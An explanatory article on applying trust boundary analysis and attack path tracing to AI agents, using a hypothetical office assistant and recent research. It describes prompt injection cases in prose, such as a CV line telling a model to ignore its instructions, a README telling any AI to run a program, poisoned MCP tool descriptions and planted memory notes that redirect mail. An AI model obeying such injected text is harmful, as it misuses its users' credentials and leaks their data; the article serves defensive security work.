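# Trust boundary analysis and attack path tracing for evaluating the security of AI agents

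## The basic ideas behind trust boundaries and attack paths

Trust boundary analysis and attack path tracing are methods from software security that engineers now also apply to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and triggers actions through tools. Trust boundary analysis lists the places where data, commands or authority pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Attack path tracing follows how an attacker could move across several of those places to cause harm. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, an agent can send emails, delete files or run commands, so its security depends on which text can influence which action.

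### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text, called its context, and produces text. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or results that the surrounding software has added. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a command shell, a database or a mail service. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tool servers. Memory keeps notes from one step or session for use in another. All of this runs on a host machine, and other agents may send messages or take over part of the work.

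The harness is the software that ties these parts together. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes it as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The guide warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. Running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access, requires separate setup.

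An agent works in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, breaks the loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The model only writes a request for a tool call. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before choosing what to do next. So a web page that the agent fetches on its second pass through the loop can shape the command it issues on its fifth. The delay can be much longer. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, notes that an attacker may insert malicious content into one component and the harm may occur later in another, for instance when the agent recalls a poisoned memory entry in a new session.

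### The vocabulary, with a web shop as the example

A **trust boundary** is a place where data, commands or authority pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In a web shop, the connection between the customer's browser and the shop's server is a trust boundary because the customer controls the browser and the shop controls the server. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) defines the term more narrowly, requiring the two sides to operate at different privilege levels. Truong-Le and colleagues also count places where the two sides have different trust assumptions. Agents need this wider definition because a stranger's email and the developer's system prompt can sit in the same context, inside the same process, at the same privilege level, so the narrower definition would not place a boundary between them.

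A crossing is a flow in one direction across a trust boundary, so the customer's order going in and the confirmation page coming out are two crossings. A control is any mechanism that restricts what passes, whether fixed code, a learned filter or a person who approves requests.

The **trusted computing base** is the set of components that the whole system's security depends on, so a fault in any one of them can compromise it. In the web shop, it includes the operating system's kernel and the database's permission checks, but not the code that resizes product photographs. Sources differ somewhat on what belongs in it for agents. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the sandboxes and validators around the tools, the storage of secrets and the indexing of private documents. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents delegate work to one another, includes only infrastructure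 such as the identity provider, the components that decide and enforce policy, the approval service and the audit log. It excludes model outputs and natural-language instructions from any source.

Part of this contrast is only apparent. Dehghantanha also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before anything executes it, and protecting the weights from tampering is consistent with distrusting what they produce. The real difference concerns the system prompt. An instruction such as "never send files outside the company" counts as a protection if the system prompt is inside the trusted computing base. Otherwise, it is a request to the model, and only code that blocks the sending counts as a protection.

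An **attacker model** states what the attacker can and cannot do. For the web shop, the attacker might be anyone who can open the site but has no staff password. *AgentTriage* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing security failures in agents, specifies an attacker for its tests who knows the public tool interfaces and may control the user's prompt, or content that arrives through a web page, a retrieved document, a tool result, a memory item or a message from a collaborator. This attacker cannot change the system policy or compromise the host operating system or the model provider. Findings hold only for the attacker model used. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of attacker, and a system that withstands an outsider who types prompts may still be compromised by somebody who publishes a malicious plugin, or by an insider who edits the configuration.

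An **entry point** is a channel through which attacker-controlled content can enter the system, such as the web shop's search box. A **critical operation** is an action whose misuse causes harm, such as running a query on the table of customer addresses.

An **attack path** is an ordered series of trust boundary crossings from something the attacker controls to a harmful effect, together with the conditions each step needs. In the web shop, a visitor types database code into the search box, the server pastes it into a query, the database runs it, and the results page displays other people's addresses. The path works only if the server doesn't keep the visitor's text separate from its own query. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query language SQL.

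A boundary is exploitable if an attacker can cause a breach of the security policy across it under the stated attacker model. Not every weakness makes a boundary exploitable. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing agents, counts a reported weakness as a real risk only if content from an external entry point can reach it and its effect can reach a critical operation despite the agent's own guardrails.

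### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Threat modelling means reviewing a system's design for what an attacker could do to it, ideally before anybody builds it. At Microsoft it goes back to *The threats to our products*, an internal document that Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote in 1999. In the version Shostack describes, engineers draw a diagram of the system, list threats, choose mitigations and then validate the result.

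The drawing is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), data flows (the arrows between elements) and external entities (people and systems outside the designer's control). Microsoft added a dotted line for trust boundaries. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, depending mostly on the trust boundaries and how much detail the engineers need to explain what happens at them.

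*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, works through the example of an invented company that collects accounting files from its salespeople's laptops. The initial diagram shows the accounting program on the laptop and the process that sends the files. The better diagram replaces both with an external entity, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's program and can send the server anything. They also discuss a data flow from the analysis process to its database, which stays entirely inside the trusted side. In theory this flow can be ignored, but in practice anything can fail, so they give it a lower priority. If the database turns out to be on another machine, however, the flow needs much closer attention. They call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram, which makes sense because where a boundary goes depends on facts about deployment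 that the person drawing it may have wrong.

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat categories, named for their initials, for checking each element of the diagram. In the table below, the security properties and elements follow Hernan and colleagues, and the meanings follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

| Category | Meaning | Property at stake | Elements to check |
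|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | Processes, external entities |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | Processes, external entities |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality | Processes, data flows, data stores |
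| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

The matching of threats to elements came from an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. Shostack does not claim that it is universal. Engineers with little security training can apply it and get repeatable results, which brainstorming does not offer. Its main weakness, which Hernan and colleagues admit, is that nobody can show that parts which are each safe from a threat remain safe when combined, and threats often appear only when parts are combined.

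### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system beyond submitting the document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's own input.

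The recruitment system has the authority to approve people and the candidate does not. Security engineers call a program a **confused deputy** when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which happened at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing data.

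Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using. He proposes capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would keep its own for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not authorise writing.

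An agent is a similar kind of deputy, since it holds its user's or company's credentials while it reads text from strangers. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data together in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and no parser tells them apart before the model predicts the next token.

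It is still unclear how deep this problem goes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without enforced separation. It compares these models to computers that keep code and data in shared memory, which attackers have long exploited by inserting data that the machine then runs as code. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics, and adds that a sensible policy may have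 to let some instructions in the data through. For example, a user who asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email wants the agent to follow the instructions in that list.

There is also some evidence that the single stream is a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports on models trained to receive the system prompt and the user's input in separate streams. These models had a lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) than ordinary models on nearly every injection benchmark, at both model sizes tested. This is encouraging, but separate streams only reduce the success rate of injection attacks, whereas parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection.

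A conventional data flow diagram assumes that a process does with incoming data only what its code prescribes. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data, with AI systems, where text from outside can act as executable intent. Applying STRIDE to the CV with the hidden line reveals no spoofing, because the candidate's identity is genuine, and no tampering, because nobody altered the file on its way. The fault appears only at the model, as something like elevation of privilege, and the diagram shows the model as one circle with arrows to every tool. David C concludes that the worst case of an injection is whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to those tools. Microsoft therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a separate security boundary, although a conventional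 diagram would hide it inside a process. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so one failed attack does not prove that a boundary crossing is safe.

Even so, practitioners still use the older tools. OpenAI still recommends STRIDE for agents, but also says to trace the path from untrusted context to a requested action and identify the independent boundary that limits the action's effect.

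### From a list to a path

That added instruction marks the difference between the two methods. A boundary list shows where trust changes, while a path shows how a series of crossings ends in harm. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* makes the same point about company networks. Defenders keep inventories of their assets, but security relationships connect those assets, so an attacker who gets in anywhere on the graph can move along the connections.

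Dehghantanha's example shows the same thing in an agent. A user asks a coding assistant with web access and a shell to find popular Python projects and set one up. A list of boundaries would include web content entering the context and model output reaching the shell. Neither looks alarming, since the task requires both. Suppose an attacker has added a line to one project's README file telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The attack path runs from the README into the context, then through the model's plan and the shell to the attacker's program running on the host. It needs four conditions: the assistant picks that project, the harness passes on the raw text, the model follows the instruction, and the shell accepts the command without a check. If any condition isn't met, this path is blocked, though another may remain.

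Attack path tracing in turn depends on boundary analysis, because an analyst who leaves a boundary off the list will miss every path that crosses it.

Trust boundary analysis starts with a description of the system as it actually runs. For an AI system, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists the parts to map as prompt construction, memory access, tool invocation, external data intake and human approval points. The analyst also judges who controls each part. The result is a list of boundary crossings that records, for each one, the two sides, what passes between them and which control, if any, restricts it.

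Attack path tracing uses that list, an attacker model, the entry points open to that attacker and the critical operations to protect. Each resulting path lists its steps in order, the condition for every step and the controls that could interrupt it. Analysts may record the paths as an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that achieve it, or as an attack graph, which shows how steps enable one another. A path is a hypothesis until someone has made it work in the running system.

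## How the trust boundaries of an agent are listed

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its staff an office assistant that can read the mail of the employee using it, open web pages, search internal documents, keep notes between sessions, and send mail. An employee might typically ask it to find a supplier's latest quote, compare it with prices on the web, and mail a summary to the purchasing team. To list the assistant's trust boundaries, an analyst takes an inventory, draws the flows, identifies who controls each source, assigns trust levels, marks every flow where the trust level changes, and records what passes there.

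### From an inventory to a list

The inventory lists the assistant's components and credentials. The components are the model, the harness, the system prompt, a mail connector, a browser, a document search and a memory store. The credentials are a token that can read and send mail from the employee's account and a read-only key to the document store. Credentials belong in the inventory because an agent can misuse any right it holds, including rights that the current task doesn't need. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, describes a coding agent that only has to summarise reported issues and update a project's documentation, but runs with all of the developer's rights. Hidden instructions in one issue can therefore lead it to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address and delete the project's history. An inventory of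 only what the documentation task needs would miss the credentials file.

The analyst then draws an arrow for each movement of data or commands, one per direction. Opening a web page takes two arrows, because the assistant sends out an address that the model has written and gets a page back. An attacker could put instructions in the page and send data out in the address, so a single line labelled "web access" would hide two problems. The arrows to and from memory are easy to forget, since both ends are part of the assistant.

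For each arrow, the analyst names the people who can determine its content. Often these people don't run the component that delivers it. For example, the mail connector is the company's own software, but anyone who knows an employee's address can write what it delivers. The attacker in this example is an outsider without an employee account who controls incoming mail and web pages that the assistant reads. Users have to log in and only staff can write internal documents, so the attacker can't directly write requests or documents.

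The office assistant needs only four trust levels: the company's developers, the logged-in user, other staff, and outsiders. The agent itself is hard to assign to one of them. The security consultancy Bishop Fox, in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, which may be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another. A cautious solution is to give the context the trust level of the least trusted text in it. The assistant's output then ranks with the user's request until it opens any mail or web page, and with outsiders' text afterwards, even though the company's own harness runs the model. Most web pages contain no attack, so this rule overstates the danger on most runs. But the analyst is looking for places that may need a control, and nobody can tell in advance which page will contain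 an attack.

After assigning trust levels, the analyst can mark the crossings. An incoming flow crosses a boundary if its source is less trusted than the place where it arrives. Even internal documents cross a boundary, because a colleague's text enters a context that acts with the user's credentials. An outgoing flow crosses a boundary if the recipient is not entitled to all the information the sender holds. Outgoing mail also carries authority, because the recipient sees an employee's name on it. The office assistant has eight crossings, and each counts as one boundary.

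| Boundary | Flow | Who determines the content | What passes | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | User requests into context | The logged-in employee | Requests in ordinary language | Login |
| B2 | Incoming mail into context | Anyone who can send mail, including the attacker | Messages and attachments | None |
| B3 | Web pages into context | Anyone who can write to the page, including the attacker | Page text | None |
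| B4 | Internal documents into context | Staff | Document text | Only staff can write |
| B5 | Agent writes memory | The model, under the influence of its whole context | Notes | None |
| B6 | Memory enters a later session | Whoever influenced the stored notes | Notes | None |
| B7 | Agent sends web requests | The model | Addresses and form entries | None |
| B8 | Agent sends mail | The model | Text, attachments and the employee's authority | None |

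The last column describes the assistant before anyone has hardened it. If an entry is empty, an attacker may be able to exploit the boundary, but confirming this takes further analysis.

The analyst leaves some arrows off the list on purpose. The assistant's reply to the user crosses no boundary as long as the document key opens only documents that this user may read. Text sent to and from the company that hosts the model is also left out, because the analyst trusts that company as much as the office's own servers. A bank might trust it less and add two rows. These judgements belong in the record because a reader can't otherwise tell whether the analyst considered a missing arrow harmless or forgot it.

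A checklist of typical components helps with the forgotten ones. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) because he considered STRIDE too narrow for agents. STRIDE has no categories specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and doesn't explicitly consider how several agents interact. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

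1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including the stores that the agent searches
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build agents with
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, applications and other agents

The layers group parts by function, and two parts in the same layer may deserve different trust, so the layers are not trust boundaries. Going through them can still reveal parts missing from a diagram drawn from the user's point of view. For instance, Huang includes leaks through logs and dashboards under evaluation and observability. If the office assistant's logs contained text from staff mail that the engineers reading the logs had no right to see, the flow into the logs would be a ninth boundary.

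### How finely to cut the system

Other analysts have published lists of three to eight boundaries for agents. The last column of this table shows where the office assistant's boundaries would fall in each list.

| List | What it counts | Entries | Where B1 to B8 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Seven interfaces, in both directions | User and agent; content and agent; planning and execution; agent and tool; runtime and host; memory and future sessions; supply chain and organisation | B1 under user; B2 to B4 under content; B5 and B6 under memory; B7 and B8 under planning, tool and host |
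| Truong-Le and colleagues | Seven transitions, in one direction | External content that enters the context; results of retrieval; memory that a session loads; the agent's calls to tools; its use of the runtime; exchanges between agents; what developers take from registries | B2 and B3 under external content; B4 under retrieval; B6 under memory; B7 and B8 under tool; no clear place for B1 and B5 |
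| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Eight zones | User; healthcare platform; external resources; orchestrator; LLM interaction; external communication; model management; data logging | Depends on which zone holds each component |
| T Y and Nath | Three boundaries | Model; context; execution | B1 to B6 under context; B7 and B8 under execution |

Chen and colleagues and Truong-Le and colleagues each list seven trust boundaries, but only the first list has one between the user and the agent, and only the second has one between agents. Chen and colleagues also put all outside content under one heading, which would merge B2, B3 and B4 even though the attacker in the office example can write only mail and web pages. However, their list would split B8 into three boundaries, since sending one mail would cross from planning to execution, from the agent to a tool, and from the runtime to the host.

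*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides an invented healthcare system into zones with different privilege levels, from which it later builds attack trees. A boundary in the sense used here is a flow between two zones. Eight zones have 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, so the system could have up to 56 kinds of crossing, although most pairs probably exchange nothing. The paper treats flows between zones as potential attack paths and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure because the parts trust each other. The placement of zones therefore determines which flows are examined. The paper's orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the system, includes a store for intermediate data. If the office assistant's memory were part of an orchestrator zone in the same way, B5 and B6 would be flows inside that zone, and the analysis would leave them out, along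 with any attack that works by planting a false note.

The shortest list, in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026), has three boundaries. The paper surveys agents that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems to find weaknesses. The model boundary separates the language model from the agent software around it, and attackers cross it by poisoning training data or model updates. The context boundary separates trusted system instructions from everything the agent receives while it runs. The execution boundary separates text from real actions. This list suits a survey that sorts attacks on many differently built agents into a few groups, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding where to put a mail filter, because mail, web pages, documents and memory all share the context boundary.

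The number of trust boundaries depends on how finely the analyst divides the system. Suppose each component belongs to one zone, and a flow is a crossing if its two ends are in different zones. Splitting a zone in two keeps all existing crossings and adds any flows between the halves, so a finer division can raise the count but never lower it. Analysts can also split or merge the flows themselves. If the office analyst listed the sender's details, the body and the attachments of a mail separately, B2 would become three boundaries and the total would be ten. Merging mail and web pages into "outside content" would give seven, and grouping everything into incoming text, memory and outgoing actions would give three. The software would be identical in every case, which limits what a comparison of two systems' counts can show.

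Software that lists flows automatically can produce a far more detailed list. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe their code scanner, TITO. They ran it on an agent with five tools, for running shell commands, handling files, browsing the web, querying a database and sending notifications. It listed 24 assets (including interfaces, databases and secrets) and 169 data flows between them. From these it derived nine threats, four of which were medium-severity cases of data crossing a trust boundary without a check. Most of the 169 flows would not appear on a hand-drawn diagram, and a list that long is hard to review without software.

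The categories also change over time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) has ten layers instead of seven. Even before that revision, Leath and Huang used "Layer 4" for interaction with tools and the environment, whereas Huang's original framework used it for deployment and infrastructure. Chen and colleagues count the 50 papers they reviewed under headings such as "protocol and tool" and "organisation and operator", which are not among their own seven boundaries. They count 17 papers on outside content reaching the agent and only two on registries and the supply chain, so an analyst will find much more research on B2 and B3 than on who supplied the mail connector.

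There is no single correct number of trust boundaries, but an analyst can decide how finely to divide them based on what the list is for. It makes sense to list two flows separately if different people control them or different safeguards could restrict them. The same attacker can control B2 and B3, but they belong in separate rows because a mail filter can check the sender's address, while a browser needs a list of permitted sites. An email's body and attachments can share a row until the company installs a scanner that treats attachments differently.

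### What changes while the agent runs

Memory connects sessions that look separate, so Chen and colleagues call the boundary between memory and future sessions a temporal one. This connection is easy to miss on a data flow diagram, where B5 and B6 look like an ordinary write and read. For example, the assistant might read a hostile mail on Monday and store a note saying that quotes from one supplier should always go to a certain address. On Friday, the employee asks about that supplier in a new session. The assistant opens no mail, but the attacker's text still enters through B6. If each note carries a record of the sources that were in the context when the assistant wrote it, the harness can treat this one as outsiders' text. Without such a record, the cautious rule would give the whole Friday session the outsiders' level from the start.

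Little existing work helps with this. Of the 12 defence systems that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 at least partly address the control of tool calls, but none explicitly protects stored memory. Only one of the ten benchmarks they examined includes memory attacks, and it measures whether an attack succeeds but not how long its effect lasts across sessions.

Connecting a new tool to an agent adds trust boundaries that the analyst's original list doesn't include. Suppose the company connects the office assistant to a calendar through an MCP server. Requests to the calendar and the results it returns obviously cross a boundary. So does the server's description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when to use it. Whoever runs the server writes that description, and it can affect the assistant before anyone has used the calendar. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing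 Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in such descriptions. Of the seven MCP clients tested (the programs that manage the connection on the agent's side), five had no static validation, so they passed the descriptions to the model unchecked. Human approval doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. In two of the clients, the approval window showed every parameter of a tool call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values and could approve a call without seeing the stolen data it contained.

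If the assistant delegates travel bookings to another agent, the list also needs one row for the task sent out and another for the answer that comes back. T Y and Nath note that the messages agents exchange and the reasoning state they share add trust boundaries to multi-agent systems. The booking agent may belong to the same company and have a valid login, but if it has read hotel websites, its answer can contain text from those sites. A trust level based only on the sender's identity would therefore be too high.

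Leath and Huang go further and argue from such changes that an agent's boundaries are dynamic, because the model's behaviour at runtime defines them. One user message may lead the model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the text of the message can influence which actions the model chooses.

This describes the order of crossings well, but it is less convincing as a claim about which crossings exist. The office assistant has no shell, so it can't run a shell command, whatever instructions a web page contains. The tools that the harness offers and the credentials it holds limit the possible crossings, and an analyst can read both from the code and the configuration. Leath and Huang's own scanner lists flows from source code without running the agent. A list of boundaries therefore records the crossings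 the model could make, and a particular run makes some of them in an order not fixed beforehand.

Their more practical concern is that the list goes out of date. They say first assessments are often thorough, but developers then add tools, change the system prompt and connect plugins. They recommend scanning every proposed code change and showing the developer only the threats it introduces, so that old findings don't hide new ones. A code scan would miss changes that a tool provider makes on its own server, such as a new tool description, so those need to be checked for when the agent connects.

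Designers can also make boundaries more rigid. Chen and colleagues recommend treating the model's output as a proposal that must pass fixed policy checks and tightly specified tool interfaces before the system acts on it. Their examples include CaMeL, which separates trusted control from untrusted data and restricts what tools may do with that data, and Fides, which applies formal rules about where information may flow. In an office assistant built this way, the user's request alone would determine the plan. Text from a supplier's email could provide a price for the summary, but it couldn't add a recipient.

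Fixed trust boundaries can block tasks that require the agent to learn from outside text what to do next. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a table on a website with login details from a local file. A defence that trusts only the user's request can't verify the details in the file, so it blocks the booking. In the paper's tests, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which web pages and other outside sources often contain legitimate instructions that the agent needs. This is a serious objection to fixed boundaries for open-ended work, although Zhang and Lu are promoting a competing defence and AgentDyn concentrates on the cases that are hardest for fixed designs.

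Their defence, ATrust, starts by trusting only the user's request. A small language model splits each tool result into segments and labels each segment as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust then adds the related segments to the trusted information it uses to check later steps. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Zhang and Lu report that this reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.80% to 4.37%. They describe it as an expanding trust boundary, but in the office list B2 and B3 stay where they are, and ATrust is a learned control on what may pass them. It makes the assistant more useful than a fixed rule would, but it depends on another model labelling the text correctly. It would probably admit a false detail that is relevant to the task, such as a changed bank account number in an invoice that the user has asked the assistant to pay.

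### How well people and software carry it out

There is little evidence from practice. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat-modelling methods on a system at one small company. The system, which resembles the office assistant in some ways, reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram contained 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers applied each method to the parts that use generative AI and compared the results with a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance.

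One of the ten risks did not apply to this system. Of the other nine, a STRIDE-based framework covered three and the other two methods covered four each. The STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection, even though the system reads mail from outside. All three methods missed improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it), excessive agency (giving the model more power than it needs) and supply-chain risks. So they were better at finding risks in the model's input than in what its output can do. In the office example, an analyst with the same weakness would study B2 and B3 closely and give too little attention to B7, B8 and the mail token.

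Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods and scored ThreatFinderAI highest. It was the only one of the three with supporting software. The developers also asked for templates or checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a connection to their existing ticketing system. Their ratings are first impressions, because they read a report of the results and never applied the methods. The study also began from a finished diagram, so it did not test whether two analysts would draw the same boundaries, a task that involves subjective choices about zones and trust levels.

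Software could reduce the effort. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads an architecture diagram as an image and lists threats. It extends STRIDE with a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. Several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each examine the diagram and identify threats and the components they affect. A separate reasoning model then reconciles their answers into one threat model.

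To train the vision-language models, Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic records, each pairing a diagram with labels for its components, threats and suitable countermeasures. They used two thirds for training, one sixth for validation during training and one sixth for testing, which would leave about 200 records for the test. They show how the models' error fell during training, but give no accuracy figure for the test set, such as the share of threats the models found or the share of reported threats that were real. The error on the validation records stayed above the error on the training records, and was at times about three times as high. Bandara and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its training examples.

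The ASTRIDE paper also compares a few outputs from before and after training. Before training, one model found only prompt injection at the component that processes prompts. After training, it also found poisoned context in the reasoning component and unsafe calls in the tool component. The added threats are plausible, but a few examples can't support the paper's claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy. Synthetic diagrams are also probably tidier than the ones engineers draw at work.

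ASTRIDE also depends on the diagram it receives. If the diagram of the office assistant left out the arrow from memory into later sessions, the models would miss B6. Leath and Huang avoid that dependence by scanning the code, but their scanner concentrates on the model, data and framework layers and doesn't yet cover deployment infrastructure. They report the flows it found in their example agent but give no independent list of flows that would show how many it missed.

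## How to tell whether a boundary can be exploited

An analyst can judge whether a trust boundary is exploitable by asking three questions about it:

1. Can the attacker influence what crosses?
2. Does the receiving side act on it with authority that the attacker lacks?
3. Is there no control that reliably stops the attack?

If all three answers are yes, the boundary is exploitable under the attacker model in use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, asked similar questions when they audited an agent's source code: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. An auditor can use the last question to find which code to read, but deciding whether that code is good enough is usually harder.

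### Applying the test to the office assistant

The attacker is still the outsider who controls incoming mail and web pages. For incoming flows, the receiving side is the context, and the model uses the employee's mail token and document key to act on what it reads there. For outgoing flows, the receiving side is the connector that carries out the model's request. The browser, for example, fetches any address the model writes.

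| Boundary | Can the attacker influence it? | What authority does the attacker gain? | Is a reliable control missing? | Exploitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1: user requests | No, only logged-in employees write them | None | No, there is a login | No |
| B2: incoming mail | Yes, by sending a mail | The employee's token and key | Yes | Yes |
| B3: web pages | Yes, by writing a page | The employee's token and key | Yes | Yes |
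| B4: internal documents | No, only staff write them | None | No, outsiders have no write access | No |
| B5: writing memory | Yes, through text already in the context | Writing notes that last beyond the session | Yes | Yes |
| B6: reading memory | Yes, through a planted note | The employee's token and key in a later session | Yes | Yes |
| B7: web requests | Yes, by steering the model | Sending out text that the attacker can't read | Yes | Yes |
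| B8: outgoing mail | Yes, by steering the model | Sending mail in the employee's name | Yes | Yes |

The attacker can reach B5 to B8 only through hostile text that is or was in the context. If reliable controls closed B2 and B3, and any notes planted earlier were deleted, the attacker could no longer reach B5 to B8 either.

The verdicts on B1 and B4 rely on the attacker model's assumption that requests and documents contain only the staff's own text. An employee who pastes a supplier's mail into a request carries the attacker's text across B1, and a colleague who saves the mail in a shared document carries it across B4. An analyst who expects staff to paste often should change the model and answer the first question again. The assistant can't carry text across B4, because its document key is read-only.

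In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a security conference talk, Brauchler suggests a quick way to answer the second question by imagining that an attacker has replaced the model, at least whenever it reads untrusted data. This resembles David C's worst case. In the office, that attacker could search the documents, write notes, open any web address and send mail as the employee. The analyst disregards anything the model might have refused to do and considers only the limits that the surrounding software enforces.

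### Controls that check the wrong property

An entry in the control column doesn't settle the third question, because a control can work as designed and still check the wrong thing. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, call this a semantic gap. An item passes a correctly implemented check of its form, but the check doesn't establish the property the receiving side relies on. They write Φ(A) for what the check establishes about an item A, and R(A) for what the receiving side needs to be true of it. A gap exists when Φ(A) does not logically entail R(A). Signatures and login tokens count as checks of form here because they show that an item matches a key or a rule, not that it is safe to act on.

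Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, let an attacker exploit a boundary by sending a server a string that was a valid log message. The server's security depended on the component treating logged text only as data. But the string contained a lookup command, which the component carried out by contacting a machine the attacker controlled.

The office assistant has no checks at B2, B3 or B5 to B8, so its problem there is missing controls. Semantic gaps would appear once the company began adding checks. Kim and colleagues distinguish four kinds, each of which has a counterpart in the office:

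- Identity, or who is behind an item. A correct password at B1 doesn't establish that the employee typed it.
- Spatial, or where an item can reach. A well-formed web address at B7 doesn't establish that the assistant should be contacting that site.
- Temporal, or whether something is still true. A supplier's address may have been right when the assistant stored it and wrong when a later session reads it at B6.
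- Interpretation, or what an item causes. A mail at B2 can come from the supplier's genuine account and still contain instructions to the model.

To find out whether such gaps recur, the researchers collected 81 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which public sources showed real exploitation. They excluded six because the exploited boundary had no working check of form, which left 75. They assigned a kind of gap to an incident only if the public record supported three facts about the relevant boundary: an item crossed it, the receiving side accepted the item after it passed a check, and the attack depended on a property the check had not established.

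Identity gaps appeared in 64 of the 75 incidents (85%), spatial gaps in 62 (83%), interpretation gaps in 59 (79%) and temporal gaps in 40 (53%). Five incidents involved one kind of gap, 14 involved two, and the other 56 involved three or four. A company that fixes only one kind may leave the attacker other gaps to exploit.

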